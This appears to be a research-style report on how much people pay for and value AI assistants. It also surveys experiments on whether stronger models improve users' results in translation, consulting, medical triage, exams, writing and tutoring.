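### Switching when a stronger model comes out

Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases, which suggests that at least some paying users notice differences between models and care about them. According to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to that company from a rival, or who renewed, rose by about 25%. In the following month the rise was 23%.

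The quarter is a proportional rise in a monthly rate, not the share of subscribers who switched. If 4 in every 100 people would normally have switched or renewed in a month, about 5 did. The rate also counts people who renewed, but both groups paid the company with the newer model, so this is the clearest sign in the spending data that some people respond to quality.

Part of the response to a new model may be to publicity, since a launch also brings advertising and news coverage. In Anthropic's case, the effects of publicity and of a better model are hard to separate. According to Faisal, the company's share of buyers in April 2026 was three times what it had been in January, a rise that followed the launch of Claude 4.6. But in the same period Anthropic publicly refused to let the Trump administration use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and sign-ups jumped in March.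 The Next Web (2026) reports a separate analysis of about 28 million consumers by the firm Indagari, which found that the number of people paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. Growth continued after the March jump, so the dispute doesn't explain all of it. Still, some new customers probably chose Claude because they approved of the company, not because they had compared models.

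Most users don't seem to follow releases closely. In a PYMNTS survey, people who had increased their personal use of AI most often cited saving time (55%) and getting better results (49%), with new features or model releases last. These answers are compatible with the card data, because a person can get better results from a new model without knowing it is new, and because the people who switch at a launch are a small part of the 3% who pay.

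App downloads show a different pattern. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, used app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. All the assistants tended to grow around the time of big launches, with little sign that one took users from another. Price probably explains the difference. A second assistant is free to install, and most of Zou's respondents had tried one, but a second subscription doubles the bill.

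### Why the services are close substitutes

Egan and colleagues also built a structural model, a set of equations describing how people decide what to buy. They fill in the unknown numbers in the equations with the values that best reproduce the purchases in the data. They can then use the model to predict what would happen with new prices or products.

In simplified form, a person compares every combination of subscriptions, including none. With two services, the value of having both is:

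value of both = value of ChatGPT + value of Claude + interaction − the two prices

The interaction is positive if each service makes the other more useful, and negative if they do much the same job. Suppose someone values ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $28, the interaction is −$25, and each service costs $20. ChatGPT alone leaves this person $10 better off, and Claude alone $8. Both together are worth $33 to them but cost $40, so they subscribe only to ChatGPT. If a new release raises the value of Claude by $3, Claude alone leaves them $11 better off, and they switch. A small improvement is enough because this person cares about quality and sees the two services as near-equivalents.

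It is difficult to estimate how having one AI service affects demand for another, because some people simply like AI more than others do. If many ChatGPT subscribers also pay for Claude, the two services may work well together, or enthusiasts may be buying both. Egan and colleagues separate these explanations by following people over time, using a method the economist Matthew Gentzkow published in 2007. Roughly, someone who drops one service when they take up another is treating the two as substitutes, however much they like AI.

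They found that people differ widely in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences for particular companies. 凤凰网 reports a correlation of 0.89 between people's preferences for OpenAI and for Anthropic, where 1 would mean that one preference perfectly predicted the other. As the models became more capable, the services became closer substitutes, and fewer people paid for several at once.

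These customers are very sensitive to price. 凤凰网 gives an elasticity of about −4.6, meaning that for small changes, demand falls by about 4.6% for each 1% rise in price. Faisal and 凤凰网 both extrapolate this in a straight line to a 46% fall in demand after a 10% price rise, which would be $2 on a $20 plan. If the elasticity instead stayed at −4.6 throughout the rise, demand would fall by about 35%. Either way, the company would take in less money, since 10% more from each customer can't make up for losing over a third of them. A textbook rule for a company selling one product puts the profit margin at one divided by the elasticity, which is about 22% here, or a little over $4 on a $20 subscription.

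Subscribers may value AI highly even when elasticity is this high. The person in the example values ChatGPT at $30, but would switch to Claude if ChatGPT's price rose by $3, because Claude would then be the better deal. If every company raised its price at once, fewer customers would have a better alternative, apart from the free versions.

Close substitution doesn't show saturation either. Egan and colleagues attribute it to convergence among the leading companies' models, which is also visible on Arena. They think a company could gain market power if its quality reached a level that rivals couldn't match. Their evidence comes from paying customers, however, and stops in April 2026, before the current generation of models.

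### What people would take to give up AI for a month

Card data can't show how much people value a free product, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used surveys to ask American users of generative AI what they would accept to give it up. The surveys offered people a sum of money to go without ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for one month, starting the next morning. Each person saw only one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, so nobody could bargain. The researchers estimated the spread of valuations by comparing the groups that saw different offers.

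They then fitted a curve to the answers:

share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p / median)^b)

The median is the offer that half of users would refuse, and b controls how quickly refusals fall as the offer grows. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, the largest offer. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the median from $3.39 to $11.48, though the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in one place. With these figures, b is about 0.36 for 2025 and 0.41 for 2026, which gives the following shares.

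| Offer for one month without AI | Would refuse, July 2025 | Would refuse, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 61% | 73% |
| $10 | 40% | 51% |
| $50 | 27% | 35% |
| $100 | 23% | 29% |
| $500 | 14% | 18% |

The mean is far above the median because a minority of people value AI very highly. On the 2026 curve, the 29% of users who would refuse $100 to give up AI for a month account for more than 90% of the total value, and they probably include many people who use it for work. The half of users below the median account for about 1%. They would give up AI for a month for less than the price of a pizza, as one would expect of people who use it for a few easy requests.

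The median is more trustworthy than the mean, which depends heavily on the top of the curve, where the data are thin and the curve seems too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that 12% of respondents refused $500, while the curve implies about 18%. A curve with the same form and median in which 12% refused $500 would have a mean of around $100. But the researchers don't count any value above $500, which lowers the mean.

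About 56% of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, or 115 million people, used generative AI. At a mean of $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year each, their total consumer surplus is about $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025. The rise in value per person alone would have increased the total by about $31 billion, and the rise in the number of users alone by about $20 billion. The remaining $5 billion comes from the two together.

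The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since repeated the survey. *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. This time all the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per person fell slightly.

### Better models, habit or new users

The surveys can't firmly show that better models made AI more useful, or that those gains later ran out. The rise to March fits the first idea, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call it unsurprising given how much the models had improved. The small fall between March and July could suggest the second, even though companies kept releasing stronger models.

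New users may value AI less than earlier users do. If 13 million people joined the 115 million and valued it at $70 a month, the average would fall from $124.50 to about $119 and the total would rise to about $183 billion a year, without any earlier user valuing it less. The number of users also grew before March, so new users presumably lowered the average then too. If so, the value established users placed on AI rose by more than the average did.

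Habit is harder to rule out. How often someone used AI was the strongest predictor of how much they wanted to keep it, and regular users' median valuation was $36.90 higher than that of infrequent users. Regular users may use AI more because it helps them more, but they may also have arranged their work around it and forgotten how they managed before. A small survey in December 2024 found a median valuation of only 52 cents. Better models alone probably don't explain the twentyfold rise over the next fifteen months.

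The question also compares AI with no AI, but to judge whether newer models help, the useful comparison is with older ones. Researchers could ask people how much they would need to be paid to go back to last year's model for a month, then actually pay a few of them to switch. If most people would do it for a dollar, that would be strong evidence that, in their experience, progress has levelled off. Caoui's dollar estimate doesn't provide this comparison because it depends on the July 2025 survey.

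After allowing for other differences, people who used AI for information, practical guidance, technical help or self-expression valued it more, but people who used it for writing did not. This fits the view that help with drafting is pleasant but easy to do without. The researchers also found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several, which is consistent with the card data on close substitutes.

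All the offers were hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would cope for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that these errors are probably similar in each survey, so the change over time is more informative than any single figure.

### How developers and firms differ

Companies that build software on AI models usually pay for each token through an API, which lets their programs send requests to a model, and they can change models by editing a line of code. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied this market in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models.

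Developers use models close to the frontier for programming, but mostly considerably less capable ones for translation and role-play. For those two uses, at least 90% of tokens went to models well below the best available. Demirer and colleagues conclude that in many uses the extra intelligence of a frontier model doesn't seem to justify its price. These professional buyers can test the alternatives, so their choices are better evidence that weaker models are good enough for some tasks than the choices of people who have never tried a stronger one. Altman's remark that companies still want more intelligence is therefore true mainly of particular kinds of work.

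The price of matching the best models of 2023 dropped about a thousandfold, but the average price that developers paid per token stayed roughly the same because they kept moving to better models. If their needs hadn't grown, one would expect them to have kept using models of the same quality and paid less.

When Anthropic released a new model in its mid-priced Sonnet family, the model took most of its use from earlier Sonnets and little from other companies. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded without immediately drawing use from any rival, which suggests that they served new purposes. Developers who moved from one Sonnet to the next may have spent weeks adapting a program to that family of models, whereas a consumer who asks for recipes has little to lose by switching companies after a release.

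Developers respond less to price than subscribers do. Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity just above one in magnitude, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), using OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found about −1.1. At that elasticity, if a model becomes 10% cheaper, developers use roughly 11% more of it and spend about the same in total. This figure isn't directly comparable with the −4.6 for subscribers, because it measures tokens used rather than whether a person subscribes. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured intelligence but never passed 30% of tokens, so developers evidently pay for something that benchmark scores don't capture, such as reliability or familiarity.

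Like most consumers, most firms depend mainly on one model. The share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining usage as experimentation.

Firms are also far more likely to pay. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), 50.6% of the American businesses that use the corporate card company Ramp were paying for AI in April 2026. Comparing this with the 2.9% figure for consumers exaggerates the difference, because a business counts as paying if any part of it does. If each employee independently had a 2.9% chance of needing a subscription, about half of 24-person companies would have at least one employee who needed one.

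Ramp's records show how quickly firms respond to a change in the products on offer. Of the money first-time buyers spent on OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI received about 60% in early December 2025, but Anthropic received over 73% by mid-March, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Among consumers, The New Consumer (2026) reports Consumer Edge card data in which Claude had a fraction of ChatGPT's paying users, but they spent far more on average. A few heavy users can raise the average even if nearly everyone is on a basic plan. For example, if 95 people pay $20 and 5 pay $200, the average is $29.

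### What low payment means when the free version is good

Someone who would want $100 to give up AI for a month may still refuse to pay $20 for a subscription. Suppose they value the free version at $100 a month and the paid one at $110. They would be paying $20 for an improvement worth $10. So the 3% figure is a poor measure of how much people value AI. It suggests that most of them value the upgrade at less than $20 a month.

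The number of subscribers is an even weaker measure of progress over time, because free users receive better models without paying. When OpenAI moved its free users to Luna in August, their answers improved and they had less reason to subscribe. Rapid improvement in the free tier can therefore reduce the number of subscribers. The survey data are consistent with this, since having a paid subscription added only $2.90 a month to a person's valuation once the researchers allowed for frequency of use and other characteristics. However, someone who gives up AI also saves the cost of the subscription, so the $2.90 is the value left after subtracting the price, among people who already think the subscription is worth paying for.

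People also can't value a difference they haven't seen. Most free users have never used a frontier model at length, and most Plus subscribers weren't choosing reasoning models even when they could. The companies haven't pushed them very hard to upgrade, either. In an account of the app-store study by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026), the researcher McCarthy argues that OpenAI could convert some of its free users to paid plans whenever it wanted but has chosen not to. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told NPR that the number of subscribers could quadruple, which would be about 200 million, or one in six current users. He expects the free version to stay but makes no such promise for a future assistant that acts on its own. Charging for that assistant would better test what people will pay for, because no free chat window does the same job.

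Those who do pay often do so for reasons that have little to do with the model's intelligence. Kirby Plessas, who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini, uses them for family parties and cocktail recipes, though one of them also helped her diagnose the circuit board of a broken wine cooler. She thinks the free versions are good enough for most people. Pam Dean subscribed after the free version cut her off in the middle of a task, a limit that OpenAI has since removed for text. Jim Arnold, who built a Spanish tutor in ChatGPT, had never tried the free version. He asked ChatGPT whether he should keep paying, and it answered yes.

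## Experiments on whether a stronger model helps its user more

Subscriptions and surveys show what people want and notice. To find out whether a stronger model helps people get better results, researchers have to randomly assign people to different models and grade their work. Few researchers have done this, and most of those who have used models that are now old.

When a stronger model makes no difference in such an experiment, the cause may be the model, the person's question, the person's judgement of the answer, or the task. For example, if a tenant wants a deposit back, the model may not know the relevant law, or the tenant may leave out a crucial fact, such as the date they moved out. The tenant may also ignore good advice or pick the wrong one of three suggestions. Or the task may have a ceiling, because no letter can recover more than the full deposit.

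A more knowledgeable model directly solves the problem only if the old one lacked the necessary knowledge. If a tenant's question left out a crucial fact, the model has to detect the gap and request it, which is a different skill from legal knowledge. If the tenant misjudges the advice, a better model helps only if it explains itself more clearly or stops mixing wrong suggestions with right ones. No model can help once a task is already done as well as it can be, and only that case is saturation in the strict sense. In the other cases the person could still get a better result, even if a more capable model alone doesn't provide it.

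### Faster work, but not always better work

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run the most direct tests. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators from freelance websites to translate English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or with no AI. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Experienced translators graded the work out of seven, and Merali paid a bonus for every text that scored six or more.

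Translators with AI took 31% less time than those without. Each tenfold increase in the model's compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point. Translators who had been slow on a text they translated without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones, who had less time to save.

The model was the main limit for these translators, because the text to be translated is a complete request and a professional can judge the result. Merali fitted a straight line, which gives every tenfold step the same effect, so the experiment can't show whether the gains were shrinking among the best models.

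*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, covered more varied work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as correcting a junior colleague's faulty report on opening a textile factory in Greece. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants again had either no model or one of 13, which they used through a plain chat window without tools. They earned $15, and another $15 if expert graders gave their work at least five out of seven.

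Merali's main result is that each year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8%. But Merali dated the models by months since ChatGPT's launch and counted people without AI as month zero, so the trend mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having any model at all. The line would have sloped downwards even if every model had saved people the same amount of time.

Merali avoided this problem when comparing models by compute, because that analysis covered only people who had AI. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with people taking about 6% less time, but the 95% interval runs from about 16% less to 6% more. The paper's estimate that 56% of the progress came from compute and 44% from better algorithms depends on this uncertain figure.

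Even the benefit of having any AI is less clear than it looks. Average earnings per minute rose by 81%, but average time fell by only a little over two minutes, which could be chance. A few very fast finishers can sharply raise average earnings per minute, since someone who finishes a $15 task in five minutes earns $3 a minute and someone who takes 25 minutes earns 60 cents.

Merali also had experts grade the quality of answers that the models wrote without human help on the analytical tasks, which needed no outside tools. People without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. On their own, the weaker models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 and the strongest between 5 and 6, and each tenfold increase in compute raised a model's grade by half a point. But people who used a model averaged about 4.3 whether it was weak or strong.

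People with the strongest models would have earned more money, on average, by handing in the model's answer unchanged. Neither the task nor the models had reached a ceiling, so the people were the limit. We can't tell from the grades whether they wrote poor prompts or misjudged the answers. Some may have pasted in only part of the brief and never seen an answer worth six, and others may have seen one and edited it into a four. Merali's website could monitor how people used the models, so comparing the replies they received with the work they submitted might settle this.

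Some caution is warranted because the models' own grades come from only 109 answers by 11 models, about ten each. The estimate for people using AI is also imprecise. It is consistent with a rise of about a quarter of a point per tenfold increase in compute, though not with the half point that the models achieved alone.

### Where medical conversations break down

The most important experiment for everyday use is about health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 British adults were asked to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as being a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose a course of action, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had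 considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had supplied lists of relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the models the full scenarios directly. The table shows where the relevant condition appeared, from the model's own answer to the person's.

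| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a person | Person included one in their final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. All the groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with only 43% of answers right.

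Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. Averaged over the three models, about 26 of every 100 correct answers were lost because the model never mentioned them, mainly because people described the situation incompletely. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. At least another 34 in 100 were lost because the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person left it out of their answer.

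People had little basis for choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, so a more capable model could help there.

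A rough calculation shows why better medical knowledge might not be enough. When the model mentioned a relevant condition, people included one in their answers at most about half the time. If a newer model always mentioned one and that rate stayed at half, around 50% of answers would include one. The control group was already close to that, at no more than about 48%, judging by the odds.

A newer model might also communicate better, so this calculation may be too pessimistic. Bean and colleagues say newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but that it is unclear whether their users would benefit. People with real symptoms might also describe them more fully than people acting out a written case, because they feel the pain and are more worried about it.

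Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models and real people. Recent tests of newer models mostly don't involve human users. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o judged the urgency of 42.0% of cases correctly and GPT-5 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both recognised all 28 of the most urgent cases and made their mistakes on the less urgent ones.

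Test results can depend as much on the format of the test as on the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models on the same health cases in a rigid format and a more natural one. Across five models, accuracy was 63.6% with the rigid format and 70.1% with the natural one. Neither format matches how people describe their own illnesses, because they may not know which details matter.

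Doctors deal with that problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new hospital outpatients, in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper argues that tests should check whether a model asks key questions before it answers, since ready-made cases already include the information those questions would bring out. A model that got better at asking them could overcome the limits of the person's question without knowing any more medicine.

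The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's finding that Luna gave far fewer faulty answers than the previous free model when the company tested both on written prompts. This is good evidence that the previous model had limited the quality of answers, but how much users benefited depends on what they asked and whether they followed the answers.

### People narrow the gap between models

People benefit from a stronger model on exam questions, though by less than you would expect from its own scores. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave hundreds of paid volunteers multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing which. They earned ten cents for each right answer.

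GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than the Llama model. The gap shrank to nine points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to five when they tried each question themselves first. Chang and colleagues found that people lowered GPT-4o's mathematics scores by asking ambiguous questions, whereas a benchmark supplies the full wording. People also sometimes caught the chatbot's mistakes, and the Llama model made more mistakes for them to catch.

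Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed these data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using a statistical model that separates question difficulty from people's ability. Working with GPT-4o raised a person's accuracy by about 24 points, compared with 16 for the Llama model. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so GPT-4o's eight-point advantage is plausible but not firmly established. More surprisingly, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

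Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at answering alone. People who were better at working out what information the AI had got better replies from it, although they were no better at solving problems unaided. In this experiment, users' questions often limited how much the AI helped, and this affected some people much less than others. The most able people had less to gain because they already answered many questions correctly.

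In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. People could read the manual or ask an assistant, which searched it for the five most relevant passages and passed them to a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. People with the 8-billion model gave significantly more correct answers than those with the 3-billion model. Those with the 70-billion model did not do significantly better than those with the 8-billion one, although the larger model did better when the researchers gave both models the questions directly.

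People made up much of the difference by rephrasing questions, splitting them into parts and pasting in passages they had found. But they sometimes failed to notice when an answer didn't match the question. They did worst on a question about how long a plane takes to turn around. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle. The question contributed to the mistake, but people also copied the answer down even though turning around takes only half a circle.

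With fewer than 40 people per model, Froma and colleagues could have missed a moderate advantage for the largest one. All three models also received passages from the same search program, so a larger model couldn't make up for a page the search had missed. People's ratings were an even worse guide to accuracy. The smallest assistant led to the fewest right answers, but people scored it 7.0 on a combined scale, close to the largest at 7.7 and well above the middle one at 4.4.

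### Writing and pictures

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) compares several generations of model on something close to everyday writing. The experiment randomly assigned 162 American crowd workers to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of three Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a description of their model that was accurate or made it sound better or worse than it was. They then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

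Each step up in model raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations, whatever people had been told about the model. The message and the acronyms improved, but the pictures didn't, because the same image generator drew them all and the language model only refined the request.

For the job message, most people submitted something close to the model's own draft, so the quality of the result depended mainly on the model. That may explain why more of the better model's quality carried over to the finished work here than in Merali's analytical tasks, where people seem to have lost much of it.

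The experiment doesn't show that upgrading today would help as much. Two steps up, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, cover more than two years of progress, and none of the models is from 2026. The choice of model accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores, so a person's own contribution, or noise in the marking, mattered far more. GPT-5 marked the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with one another. Its agreement with them was weakest on work done with the GPT models.

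How people's opinions of their model changed depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, and hardly at all on how good their work was. These experimental results support the idea that satisfaction can stay flat while an assistant improves.

Researchers can also measure how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the person's request. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) did this with two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The researchers took requests that people had written for the older generator and ran them on the newer one. The pictures improved, and because the wording was the same, the improvement must have come from the model. To measure what people gained by adapting their requests, the researchers then compared those pictures with ones the newer generator made from requests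 written for it. Requests written for the newer generator did little to improve the older one's pictures, because it could not follow them.

A person who receives a better model but keeps typing the same short requests gets only part of the benefit. Hour-long experiments may understate what a new model offers, because participants have little time to learn what it can do with a more detailed request.

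### Tutoring

The useful result of tutoring is what a student can do afterwards without the assistant. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Some used the original Codex, an early OpenAI coding model rather than today's agent of the same name. They did far better than the others during practice but scored 61.3% on a test without AI, against 62.9% for those who had practised unaided. A stronger model could have raised the practice scores further without teaching them any more. The limit probably lay in how the children used the help, which most closely matches cases where the limit is the person's question.

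Many trials in this literature compare AI with no AI, or different instructions for using the same assistant. In a trial at the University of Nottingham, for example, 572 students learned some Esperanto with ChatGPT, with ChatGPT and advice on how to learn from it, or with ordinary web browsing. Such designs can show whether better habits help users, but they can't show whether a better model would help them more.

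*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) reports live tests of a school tutor as it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The newer model gave away the final answer about 97% less often, which is good for learning but would annoy someone who just wanted the answer. The tutor's developers caution that newer models aren't always better in every way that matters for tutoring, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how much pupils learned.

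*StudentBench* (2026) tested more recent models on students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for graduate admissions. The tutors included humans and AI models ranging from GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off to GPT-5.5 Pro. Its main finding was that students learned as much from AI as from people. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 mini taught 90 students and GPT-5.5 Pro taught 86. In a simple comparison between two groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is large for a short course of tutoring. Detecting a slight advantage for the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro would take far more students.

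### The experiments nobody has published

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned ordinary people to the free or paid version of a current assistant and compared what they achieved. There also seems to be no trial comparing an older model with a newer one in personal finance, where a mistake about a pension or a loan can cost someone a lot of money. Merali's tasks come from paid work, and the medical trial has had no follow-up with 2026 models. No one appears to have run a trial lasting months in which people with different models chose their own questions.

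Bean and colleagues have the messages that people typed in 2024. Researchers could test the medical results at little cost by sending the opening messages to a current free model and a current paid one, and having doctors mark the replies. If both models missed the condition in the headache case because the person hadn't said that the pain was sudden, the limit would be what the question left out. If the paid model's reply included a question about how the pain started and the free model's didn't, people would have a good reason to pay.

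Old messages can't show whether people would act on the new replies, so testing that requires a new trial. The original design, with about 600 answers per group, would be large enough to reliably detect an improvement of around eight percentage points in how often people choose the right course of action.
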